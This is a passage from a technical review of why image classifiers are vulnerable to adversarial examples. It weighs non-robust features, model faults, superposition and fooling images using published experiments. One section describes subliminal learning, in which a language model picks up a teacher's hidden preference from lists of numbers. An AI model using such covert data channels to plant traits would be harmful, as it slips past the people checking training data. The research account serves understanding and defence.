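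They also questioned whether a model can always be recovered from enough examples of its outputs. A limited number of labeled points can determine a linear classifier, but researchers had failed to reconstruct a deep network from its outputs on random noise. A classifier trained on the adversarial examples that Nakkiran designed not to fool other models also did not recover the first model's behavior, even though all the labels matched the first model's predictions.

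The reply succeeds on the main point, because a model can do well on real photographs with human labels only if it has learned patterns that are useful there. But Wallace's experiments show that learning from mislabeled pictures is not by itself evidence of invisible patterns, because the model may be learning from something visible, such as a green background. The evidence that the patterns are invisible comes from the experiment with permuted labels, where anything a person can see leads to the wrong answer.

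Ilyas and colleagues also compared architectures to study transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model also fools another trained separately. They made a permuted-label dataset with a ResNet-50, a common image network, and trained five architectures on it. They also trained the same architectures in the standard way on the original images. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the permuted-label dataset, as measured on real photographs. The same was true when an attack counted as successful only if it produced the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

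Shared non-robust features would explain both results. If two architectures pick up the same faint pattern from the data, one can learn from it when it appears in a perturbation, and an attack on one will affect the other. Five architectures are a small sample, though, and similar architectures might also share faults unrelated to the data. The correlation shows that what new models learn from perturbations is related to what fools them, but it cannot by itself show that the pattern is present in the photographs.

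### Pictures with the coarse detail removed

An experiment with filtered images avoids the distillation objection because it needs no first model. We can describe any image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that form large areas of light and dark to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. A high-pass filter removes the broad waves and keeps the fine ones, and a low-pass filter does the opposite. Both apply one fixed rule to every image, whatever its label.

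*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports on ImageNet models trained and tested on severely filtered photographs. High-pass filtering made the images nearly invisible to people, yet the models reached more than 50% accuracy. Accuracy was still above 30% with low-pass filtering, which made the images look like simple globs of color. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give about 0.1%.

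This is the most direct evidence that photographs contain predictive patterns people do not normally notice, because people supplied the labels and no trained network was used to make the pictures. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed it as a complement to their own result.

This experiment does not establish that standard models use the same patterns when they can also see the rest of the picture, because these models had only the filtered images to learn from. *A Fourier Perspective* describes a connection with the perturbations of Ilyas and colleagues as likely but does not test it. The fine detail became visible in the paper's illustrations once the researchers rescaled its contrast, so at least some of it may be "invisible" only in the sense that it is too faint for people to notice in an ordinary photograph. That is a weaker claim than that people could never understand it.

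### Learners that never see a label

If a pattern is really part of an image, we might expect it to help any system that learns about images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tested this with three kinds of *self-supervised* learner, which train without labels. A contrastive learner, here SimCLR, learns to represent altered versions of the same picture similarly and different pictures differently. A masked-image learner learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added during training.

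The researchers trained each learner on the robust dataset and on the non-robust dataset, both made by matching a supervised classifier's representation. They put a linear classifier on top of each learner's representation, trained it on the same dataset with labels, and tested it on real photographs. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original photographs, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

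The table shows some of these ratios for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes.

| Learner | Robust dataset | Non-robust dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, the contrastive learner's ratio was 0.791 with the robust dataset and 0.433 with the non-robust one. The lowest ratio for any learner with the non-robust dataset was 0.307. Non-robust features also transferred poorly in the other direction. A dataset containing a contrastive model's non-robust features gave a contrastive learner 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a supervised learner only 18.71%.

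Adversarial examples also transferred well between different supervised architectures but poorly between kinds of learning, even when the architecture was the same. An attack on the full contrastive objective lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. The separation was not complete, however, since a simpler attack that only pushed the picture's representation away from the original's lowered accuracy to 33.20%.

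*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, which would count against the idea that they are ordinary parts of an image like color or shape. But its comparison of robust and non-robust datasets puts faint patterns at a disadvantage. Pictures in the robust dataset could be changed without limit, so they visibly resemble their labeled class, while pictures in the non-robust dataset could differ from a random photograph by an L2 distance of at most 0.5.

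A masked-image learner gains little from representing such a small change, because ignoring it barely increases the error when filling in a patch. A contrastive learner can tell two photographs apart by their visible content, which in this dataset is unrelated to the label. The faint pattern is worth learning only when the model is trained on labels. We would therefore expect self-supervised learners to score poorly even if the pattern predicted the label perfectly.

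The result shows that the usefulness of a non-robust feature depends on the training objective as well as the data. It doesn't undermine the permuted-label result, which the researchers did not repeat with these learners, or the filtering experiment. Training on a robust dataset from a supervised model did not reliably make these learners robust. Under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 4/255, the worst of the four kept an accuracy of 0.23%.

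### A preference passed on through numbers

By contrast, language models can learn from seemingly meaningless data, and what they learn can be unrelated to the data's subject. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure.

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
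2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

In one test, where the animal was a wolf, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in as many as 50.4% afterward. The effect depended largely on the standard opening instructions that had accompanied the student's training data. Without them, the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers.

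At first, this seemed to work only if the teacher and the student had started from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation, which we can sketch with a little calculus. Let the two models share the starting weights θ₀, and let the teacher's extra training move its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input x, this changes the teacher's output by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student learns to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its first step changes its weights by

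η · J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is η‖J(x)Δ‖², which cannot be negative. The student's weights therefore move in the teacher's direction, or at least not against it, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher's numbers can bring along a preference for cats because the same weights affect both. A student with different starting weights has different slopes, so the guarantee disappears.

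A feature of the data, by contrast, does not depend on a learner's starting weights. If a faint texture appears more often in photographs of cats than of dogs, a separate learner with enough examples could discover it without any access to the first model. But nothing outside the teacher connects the list "845, 778, 982" with cats. If only a near-copy of the teacher can pick up the preference, the numbers must carry information about the teacher's weights that another model can use only to the extent that the two are alike.

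Later work has shown that the limit is not absolute. Tang and colleagues varied the starting weights, training data order, size and architecture of small language models. They counted a run as a success if the student favored the target animal more than every comparison student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. With identical starting models, 97% of runs succeeded, and the median increase among the successes was 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19% succeeded, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Between different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

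Tang and colleagues also found that the numbers' frequencies alone could pass on part of the preference. In one family of models, 40 to 92% of the effect remained when they replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies. They disagree with Nief and colleagues about the cause. Nief and colleagues saw the effect vanish unless they trained only a small add-on to the model's weights, a method called LoRA, but Tang and colleagues produced it while training all the weights of a small model.

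In another version of the experiment, the student wrote its own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Starting from the same model as the teacher then gave the student no consistent advantage. However, those probabilities include the animal names, so the signal is less hidden than in a list of numbers. When a small model taught a larger one using only the ten most likely next words at each point, the effect almost disappeared once the researchers excluded the animal names.

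Transfer to a different model is therefore weaker evidence for a feature of the data than it seemed in 2019, since even an arbitrary preference can sometimes transfer. The image experiments also had an external test, because the classifier trained on permuted labels was scored against human labels on photographs that neither model had seen in training. Subliminal learning has no such test, since a student that comes to prefer wolves agrees with its teacher but hasn't learned a fact about wolves or numbers.

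## Which adversarial patterns are faults of the model?

The permuted-label experiment showed that some of the patterns an ordinary attack changes help to label real photographs. It did not show how much of the change is useful in this way, or that every attack works like this. An attack can also exploit a fault unrelated to the task, such as the weight on the always-black pixel, which training never corrected. If a network's maximizing input depended mainly on such faults, the artifact reading would be right. Researchers have since made attacks that use only these faults, found data on which standard training creates them even though there is no fragile pattern to learn, and estimated how many ordinary attacks rely on such faults.

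### Attacks that work on only one network

Suppose two networks learn the best weights for the coarse and fine features, 1 and 40, but happen to start training with different weights on the black pixel x₄, −50 in the first and 30 in the second. Since x₄ is always zero in the data, training never changes those weights. For a typical input from class +1, both networks have log-odds of +10. Raising x₄ by 0.2 changes the log-odds to −10 in the first network and +22 in the second, so only the first network's answer flips.

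Nakkiran designed an attack that searches for changes like this. It targets one network f with the help of an ensemble, a group of networks f_i trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Each step moves the image in the direction that lowers

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

where t is the target class and y the true label. The loss on f pulls that network toward the wrong answer, and the average loss keeps the ensemble on the right one. A pattern that all the networks learned from the data lowers one loss and raises the other, so the search has to use something peculiar to f.

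He attacked a ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with an ensemble of ten others, then tested the altered images on a newly trained ResNet18. He also repeated the permuted-label experiment with both kinds of attack. The last two columns show how often a classifier trained on the altered images gave real test photographs their true label, and how often it gave them the shifted label paired with the visible object in training.

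| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Retrained: true label | Retrained: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| With ensemble, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| With ensemble, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Almost every photograph therefore has a perturbation within the usual budget that fools one network and practically no other. A classifier trained on these images learns, as a person would, that cats are called "deer". The two-feature example gives the same result. If the attack changes only the black pixel, the coarse and fine features both still indicate the original class. A learner trained on the swapped labels reverses both features and gets 1.3% of clean inputs right.

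This test could miss a faint deer pattern, because the ensemble's loss also falls if the attack makes a cat more cat-like in ways that people cannot see, and these additions could keep the new classifier from learning the deer pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment with permuted labels and with random ones. Extra cat patterns cannot mislead the classifier when labels are random, because the original class is unrelated to the new label. With random labels, ordinary attacks gave 62.0% accuracy, but the non-transferring ones gave 11.3%, barely above guessing. The non-transferring perturbations therefore seem to contain almost nothing useful about the target class.

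### When the visible features win

In the table's first row, the classifier trained on ordinary L∞ attacks gave the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the true label 23.7% of the time, so it had learned more from the visible animals than from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues found the opposite with their own permuted-label dataset.

In their reply to Nakkiran's comment, Engstrom and colleagues wrote that their thesis only requires some adversarial examples to come from useful features, because fixing every fault in a model would then still leave it vulnerable. They also pointed to the balance in their own dataset, arguing that if attacks leaked only a little useful information, a new model would mostly follow the visible content.

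By that standard, the L∞ attacks in Nakkiran's experiment leaked only a little. He used ten steps within an L∞ budget of 8/255, whereas the earlier attacks used a hundred steps within an L2 budget of 0.5. Whether a new classifier learns from the perturbation or the visible animal evidently depends on such details. Still, 23.7% is far above the 2.5% that a classifier reached when it could learn only from the visible animals, so even his attacks added something that helps with real photographs.

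Engstrom and colleagues also thought Nakkiran's images supported their view. The images did not transfer, and models trained on them learned nothing useful, so his dataset fit the trend in the group's comparison of architectures.

### Noisy labels and black squares

Nakkiran also looked for a task where any vulnerability would have to come from the model. The images are the size of CIFAR-10 pictures and either all white (every pixel at +1) or all black (every pixel at −1). Each pixel gets random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A weighted sum of the pixels separates black from white perfectly, even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9.

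In one experiment, a ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 noisy images, some of them mislabeled. After one pass through the data, the network was robust. Once it had fit 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel, a tenth of the noise already present, was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image.

The wrong labels explain the difference. A white square labeled "black" has many neighbors labeled "white" that are nearly identical, differing only in pixel noise. To fit them all, the network must change its output over tiny distances, and these abrupt changes also affect images it has never seen. Nakkiran found that the effect requires both pixel noise and wrong labels.

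Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the squares experiment demonstrates that overfitting can cause adversarial examples. We can't infer from it how much of the vulnerability of ordinary photo classifiers comes from overfitting, because a tenth of the labels were deliberately wrong and the images contained nothing else to learn.

### Rare errors close to every point

Wrong labels are not necessary, however. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses data with no noise in the labels and only one property that predicts them, distance from the origin. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions. One class lies at a distance of exactly 1 from the origin and the other at exactly 1.3, so the classes form two concentric spheres.

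"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network that was trained on 50 million points and made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search by gradient steps still found errors. Each step ended by rescaling the point to its original length, so its true class could not change. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error found was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Although 0.18 is more than half the 0.3 gap between the spheres, the network is clearly wrong about each of these points because they lie exactly on the inner sphere.

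A simpler network shows how this can happen. After a rotation of the coordinates, it assigns a point z to the inner sphere if

Σ α_i · z_i² < 1

where training sets the 500 coefficients α_i. The network is perfect only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. Trained on a million points, it again made no errors on 20 million new ones, yet most of its coefficients were outside this range (325 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a caption). A random point in 500 dimensions spreads its length over all the coordinates. The sum is therefore close to the average coefficient, and values that are too high cancel values that are too low. An attacker can move the point toward the axes with high coefficients until the sum passes 1.

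These errors cannot come from a predictive pattern that people fail to see, because only length predicts the class. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes gradient descent as "too smart" if models use fragile but predictive patterns, but too crude on the spheres to get every part of the boundary right. With unlimited new data, the simpler network reached a perfect solution. But when Gilmer and colleagues started it from perfect coefficients and continued training, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, because rare points hardly affect an average.

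Gilmer and colleagues also proved that any model with a few errors on the inner sphere must have them close to most points. If a fraction μ of that sphere is wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million only raises it to 0.23.

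The theorem does not carry over directly to pictures. For handwritten digits, a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data lies 6.59 away from an image on average. A real network with 0.7% errors had an average distance of only 1.3. The network's errors could geometrically have been much farther away, so most of their closeness needs another explanation.

Later theory also doesn't settle the question in general. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews a proof that even perfect classifiers have adversarial examples if the data fill a high-dimensional cube without being too concentrated anywhere. It also cites a result that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class occupies a small enough region. For the spheres, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a nearly perfect robust classifier, although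 common methods fail on this data.

### How stored features add up

Another explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A layer with 100 dimensions can hold 100 features without overlap by giving each a perpendicular direction, and many more if the directions only need to be nearly perpendicular. Superposition works because most features are absent from most inputs.

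The cost is interference. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, a later layer that looks for feature j receives

a_j + Σ a_i · (v_i · v_j), summed over all i other than j

The sum includes interference from other features. As an invented example, suppose the layer stores whiskers and 900 other features, each with an overlap of 0.1 or −0.1 with whiskers. A photograph that activates nine of the others at strength 1 typically produces interference of about 0.3, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. The network can learn to ignore signals that weak.

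An attacker can use all the overlaps at once. Suppose the attacker can change the features by a total L2 distance of 0.5. Changing only whiskers would raise the whisker signal by 0.5. The best attack instead raises whiskers by 0.16 and moves each of the 900 other features by only 0.016, up or down to match the sign of its overlap. This raises the signal by 1.58, and nine-tenths of the increase comes from features unrelated to whiskers.

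This calculation leaves out the pixels, which an attacker would have to change to produce these features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that the effect grows through the network, because unwanted features in one layer can be used to attack the next.

It is not obvious whether this is a fault of the model or a property of the data. The 900 features may all be real properties of photographs, but they are connected with whiskers only through the way the network stores them. The attack still changes the whisker feature ten times as much as any other single feature. A new network that stores features differently could therefore learn something true about whiskers from such an attack, even if most of the attack's effect on the original network came from interference. Gorton and Lewis likewise suggest that perturbations contain mixtures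 of useful features, which would explain the results with mislabeled images, but they did not test this.

### The early evidence for superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) first measured the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. The researchers trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. They controlled superposition through sparsity, the share of features that are zero in a typical input. As sparsity rose, the networks represented more features, and their vulnerability to an L2 attack one tenth the size of the average input more than tripled. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension, measured as the sum of the squared weights divided by the width of the narrow layer.

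This measure is meaningful in the toy model but does not transfer to an image classifier. The toy model uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so rescaling them would spoil its output. In many ordinary networks, however, multiplying one layer's weights by ten would multiply the measure by a hundred without changing which class scores highest.

A correlation between packing and vulnerability also doesn't show that packing causes the vulnerability. Changing the sparsity changes both the data and the network, and a network that represents more features gives an attacker more to manipulate, even apart from interference. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, and noted that good explanations exist without it.

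### From toy models to ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 versions of a similar toy model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, at different sparsities. They again found that vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. To test whether reducing vulnerability also reduces superposition, they then trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. With the same data distribution and sparsity, this robust training produced networks with fewer features per dimension.

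However, the amount of superposition did not fully explain how well the networks resisted attacks. The robustly trained networks often resisted them better than other networks with the same number of features per dimension, and the researchers suspect that the arrangement of the features also matters.

They compared versions of a real image classifier, ResNet18, trained on ImageNet with four levels of robustness. Superposition can't be measured directly in such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its layers. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Its reconstruction error should be larger when the layer represents more features. The error fell as robustness increased.

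If reconstruction error is a good proxy for superposition, this shows that robustness affects superposition, but it doesn't show the reverse. Robust training might also make activations easier to reconstruct for another reason, such as by reducing the variety in what a layer represents, though Gorton and Lewis could think of no alternative explanation. They couldn't change superposition in ResNet18 to see whether robustness changed too, so they couldn't estimate how much of the model's vulnerability superposition causes.

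They also counted the dictionary features active in the last group of layers. The average was 126 for clean images and 351 for images attacked with projected gradient descent. We would expect an increase if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But the one-step attack raised the count only to 128, and any image unlike the training data might also activate extra features.

### Changing superposition directly

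Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, varied the amount of superposition by changing the width of a network's narrow layer. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so they could recompute the correct label after every attack and count as mistakes only the answers that didn't match it.

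When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With a two-dimensional layer, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Gradient search found attacks that closely matched those the researchers calculated from the overlaps between stored features.

Their results show that an attack can transfer between networks without using a pattern that predicts the target class. When the classes' evidence was uncorrelated, networks with different random starts arranged it differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When a strong pattern of correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred. Separately trained networks can therefore share a fault if the data lead them to pack their features in the same way.

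The evidence that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability is weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, a type of image network. On CIFAR-10, when the layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between stored classes strongly predicted how an attack affected the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, enough for each class to have its own, the correlation was 0.16. Accuracy under attack remained low at every width, so removing the need for superposition in that one layer did not make the classifier robust. Earlier layers may still have used superposition, or the vulnerability may have had another source. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but is not its only possible cause.

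### A link between superposition and non-robust features

A toy experiment from August 2026 suggests that the two explanations may be parts of a single explanation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* used the setup of Gorton and Lewis but made 30 of the 100 features robust and the other 70 non-robust. Robust training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at each of the four sparsity levels tested, while standard training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. If robust training causes a network to drop non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store, which reduces superposition.

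The split was clean partly because of the experiment's design. The robust features were 30 times as large as the others, so losing a non-robust feature added about 900 times less squared error than losing a robust one, and keeping it did little to help a network under attack. The task was also reconstruction, with no labels to predict, so the experiment did not test whether the dropped features were useful for classification. Nobody has yet shown the same chain of causes in a real image classifier.

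### Sorting ordinary attacks

None of these experiments measures how often an ordinary attack exploits a fault. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026) tried to measure this, using Nakkiran's idea of comparing networks that differ only in their random starting weights. The researchers attacked one network and ran each successful adversarial example through four others. They measured how much the four networks' average output changed from the original image to the altered one, then divided this by the typical difference in output between real photographs of the two classes. A score near 1 means the other networks' output changed about as much as it would between a real cat and a real deer, for example. A score near 0 means it barely changed, so the attack probably used a fault of the attacked network.

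The table gives the share of successful attacks with low scores for networks with standard training. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| L∞ budget | CIFAR-10, score below 0.01 | CIFAR-10, score below 0.10 | SVHN, score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23.1% | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 14.3% | 39.6% | 34.7% |
| 5/255 | 0.3% | 14.5% | 21.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.3% |

Faults are common among the patterns found by the weakest attacks and very rare among those found at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a budget that many studies use. Faults still exist at this budget, since Nakkiran found one near almost every image, but an ordinary search that can make changes this large tends to alter something that other networks also respond to.

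One further test suggests that the score measures a real difference. The researchers randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recolored the attacked images, as they had the training photographs. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Examples made to fool only one network kept it 3.9% of the time and usually went back to the original label. Real photographs keep their labels under such changes, so we would expect the same of a pattern that really belongs to a class.

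The other test used sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep its loss low under the worst small change to its weights. At a budget of 3/255, it reduced the share of CIFAR-10 attacks scoring below 0.10 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the smallest L2 change that could alter the patterns shared with other networks stayed at about 0.38, compared with 1.61 after robust training. The method seems to remove some faults but leave the network as dependent on fragile patterns as before.

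The score also helped to explain why networks trained on the robust dataset from the previous section are much less robust than the model used to make it. Only 9.6% of the successful 8/255 attacks on such a network scored below 0.10. Most of the successful attacks changed patterns that similarly trained networks shared, so the researchers concluded that the missing robustness was mainly due to the return of non-robust features rather than to faults that good data cannot prevent.

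### How much is fault and how much is feature?

The paper predicts a continuous range between the two kinds of example, so the shares above depend on the cutoff. At 1/255 on CIFAR-10, faults make up about a quarter of successful attacks with the strict cutoff and nearly two-thirds with the looser one.

A high score is also weaker evidence than a low one. If other networks don't respond to a perturbation, it probably doesn't contain a pattern that any network would learn from the data, but if they do respond, the cause may be either a predictive pattern or a shared fault of the kind that Stevinson and colleagues produced. At 8/255, 99.8% of attacks score above 0.10, so by this measure at most that share mainly use predictive patterns.

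The permuted-label experiment rules out shared faults as the whole explanation, because shared faults would not help a new classifier label real photographs. But the experiment measures only the combined effect of a whole dataset, so it doesn't show how many of the images, or how much of each perturbation, carried the useful signal.

The evidence therefore supports a mixture of predictive patterns and model faults, in proportions that depend on the attack. At common perturbation budgets, ordinary attacks on these small-image classifiers contain predictive patterns and an unknown amount of fault shared between networks. Faults of a single network matter most when the budget is very small or when an attacker deliberately avoids everything other networks have learned.

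## Why is the highest-scoring image noise even when the classifier is accurate?

An attack with a small budget mostly moves a pattern between values found in real images. In the two-feature example, a small shift made the fine feature look typical of the other class. A search for a maximizing input does not have to stay close to any photograph, so it can push a pattern far beyond any value in the data. Evidence such as the permuted-label result shows that the pattern predicts the label on photographs, but not that it does so at these extreme values. A classifier can therefore make the best possible use of its data and still have a maximizing input that resembles no member of the class.

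### The highest log-odds in the two-feature example

The best classifier in that example gives log-odds of 2(x₁ + 40x₂) in favor of class +1, or 10 for a typical member at (1, 0.1). The score rises without limit as the features grow, so there is no highest-scoring input until we restrict the search. Suppose we only allow inputs of length 1, about the length of the typical member. When a score is a weighted sum, the highest-scoring input of a given length points in the same direction as the weights. Dividing (1, 40) by its length, √1601, gives

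x* = (0.025, 1.0)

with log-odds of 2√1601, or about 80.

This input consists almost entirely of the fine feature. Its coarse value is close to zero, halfway between the two classes, so a person who perceives only the coarse feature would see no sign of either class. Its fine value is ten times the class average and 18 standard deviations above it.

Class +1 practically never produces such an input, because its probability density there is about 10⁷⁰ times lower than at its center. But class −1 is even less likely to produce it, with a density about 10¹⁰⁵ times lower than at its center, and the classifier only compares the two densities. If we knew the input came from one of these classes, class +1 would be the right answer.

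Bayes' rule separates the two questions involved:

P(y | x) = p(x | y) · P(y) / p(x)

A classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of the label given the input. How typical an input is of a class depends on p(x | y), the probability of the input given the label. Converting one to the other also requires p(x), which measures how common the input is overall, and standard training does not require a classifier to learn it. For class +1, p(x | y) is highest at the class center, (1, 0.1).

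*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) proposes a leading explanation for why networks confidently label unrecognizable images. In a high-dimensional space, the region a classifier assigns to a class can be much larger than the region the class's examples occupy, so an input deep inside the assigned region can get a very confident label without resembling any example. A model that also estimated p(x), the probability density of inputs, could discount such images, but the generative models of 2014 could not handle data as varied as ImageNet.

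The data also don't determine how the score behaves at extreme values. Suppose a classifier treats any fine value above 0.3 as 0.3, and any value below −0.3 as −0.3. Only about 3 in 100,000 members of class +1 have a fine value above 0.3, and the cap almost never changes an answer, so accuracy stays the same. But the highest-scoring input of length 1 is now (0.95, 0.3), with log-odds of about 26. Its coarse value is typical of the class, and its fine value is only 4 standard deviations above the class mean.

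The capped and uncapped classifiers agree on nearly all real inputs, but the uncapped classifier's maximizing input looks like static, while the capped classifier's looks almost normal. The alien-concept and artifact readings each explain part of the static, because the data justify the fine feature's large weight but do not determine how far a search can exaggerate it. A maximizing input's strange appearance alone is therefore not evidence that either classifier learned the wrong category.

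### Fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their searches would produce recognizable pictures. They tested a network for handwritten digits and an ImageNet network, mainly with an evolutionary algorithm. For each class, the algorithm keeps the image that has received the highest confidence so far. It repeatedly mutates a randomly chosen image and stores the result for any class where it beats the current best. The algorithm uses only the network's confidence, not gradients.

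The images were encoded in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel mutates independently. In the pattern encoding, a small network computes each pixel's color from its position, so a single mutation can change the whole image and often produces symmetry or repetition.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Pattern | 200 | 99.99% |
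| ImageNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Pattern | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The direct encoding produced static and mostly failed on ImageNet, but reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The pattern encoding produced bold, regular designs. Gradient ascent on the ImageNet network produced another kind of image, also mostly unrecognizable, with 99.99% confidence. The look of a fooling image therefore depends heavily on how the search represents images. Because the evolutionary search did not use gradients, its results also show that faulty gradients cannot be the only reason unrecognizable images score highly.

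Many of the regular designs made some sense once people knew the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When the researchers removed some of the repeated elements, confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising the score. No photograph in the training set shows an endless field of buttons, so training did little to lower the network's score for such an image. Among 1,000 possible labels, "remote control" may be the best guess for it. This fits the explanation from Bayes' rule, although Nguyen and colleagues also concluded that networks tend to learn local features more than the overall structure of objects.

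Some of these patterns worked on more than one network. When the researchers gave images evolved for one ImageNet network to another that differed only in its random starting weights, 64.4% received the same label, but only 6.1% received it with at least 99% confidence from both networks. Between two architectures, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, about a fifth of the labels matched, compared with roughly 0.1% for random guessing. The searches thus exploited both shared patterns and quirks of single networks, much like the small attacks discussed earlier.

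One possible remedy is to give the classifier a label for images that belong to no class. Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to the training set as an extra class, retrained the network and evolved new fooling images against it. For digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not help, even though the extra class had grown to a quarter of the training set. For ImageNet, a single round lowered the network's median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%.

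However, the retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures in the extra class. Visitors to a website had evolved these pictures with the same kind of pattern encoding. The network had apparently learned to detect the style of the encoding, which is easier than learning which images are unlike photographs.

### What the gradient and the starting image add

A gradient search also adds patterns from the network's architecture. Many image networks use strided convolutions, in which a small filter moves across the image in steps of more than one pixel. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every other pixel lies under two filter positions and the pixels between them lie under one. The gradient at a pixel sums the effects from every filter position that covers it, so it tends to be larger on every other pixel. In two dimensions this makes a checkerboard.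 *Feature Visualization* found such checkerboards at each strided convolution and at each pooling layer, where neighboring values are condensed into one. It describes them as an important cause of the high-frequency noise but not a complete explanation.

Part of the noise may be left over from the start of the search. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) observes that gradient steps barely change the parts of an image that do not affect the score, so these areas stay mostly as they were and are essentially noise. The paper hides them with a transparency map that shows only the areas that received large gradients during the search. If a search for the highest-scoring cat image starts from random pixels, static in a corner that does not affect the score is therefore not evidence of what the model has learned about cats.

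### Why the choice of variables matters

The direction in which a score rises fastest depends on the units of measurement. Suppose we measure each number in the two-feature example in units of its standard deviation within a class, so that u₁ = x₁ and u₂ = x₂/0.05. The log-odds become 2u₁ + 4u₂, and a search starting from zero moves twice as fast in u₂ as in u₁. In the original units, this search moves along the line through (1, 0.1), the center of class +1.

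In the original units, the search moved almost at right angles to that line and produced static. If we instead limit the input's length in the new units to √5, the same classifier's highest-scoring input is exactly the class center, a perfect example of the class.

*Feature Visualization* applies a similar idea to images. It searches over the broad and fine waves that make up an image, rescaled so that all frequencies have equal energy, and adjusts for the usual correlations between colors. This reduced high-frequency patterns and produced better images faster.

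Changing variables affects which maximum the search approaches and how fast, but it does not remove any maximum, because every image that scored highly before still does. The article leaves open whether the new variables only speed up the search or also lead it to different maxima. The results kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so even long searches had not finished.

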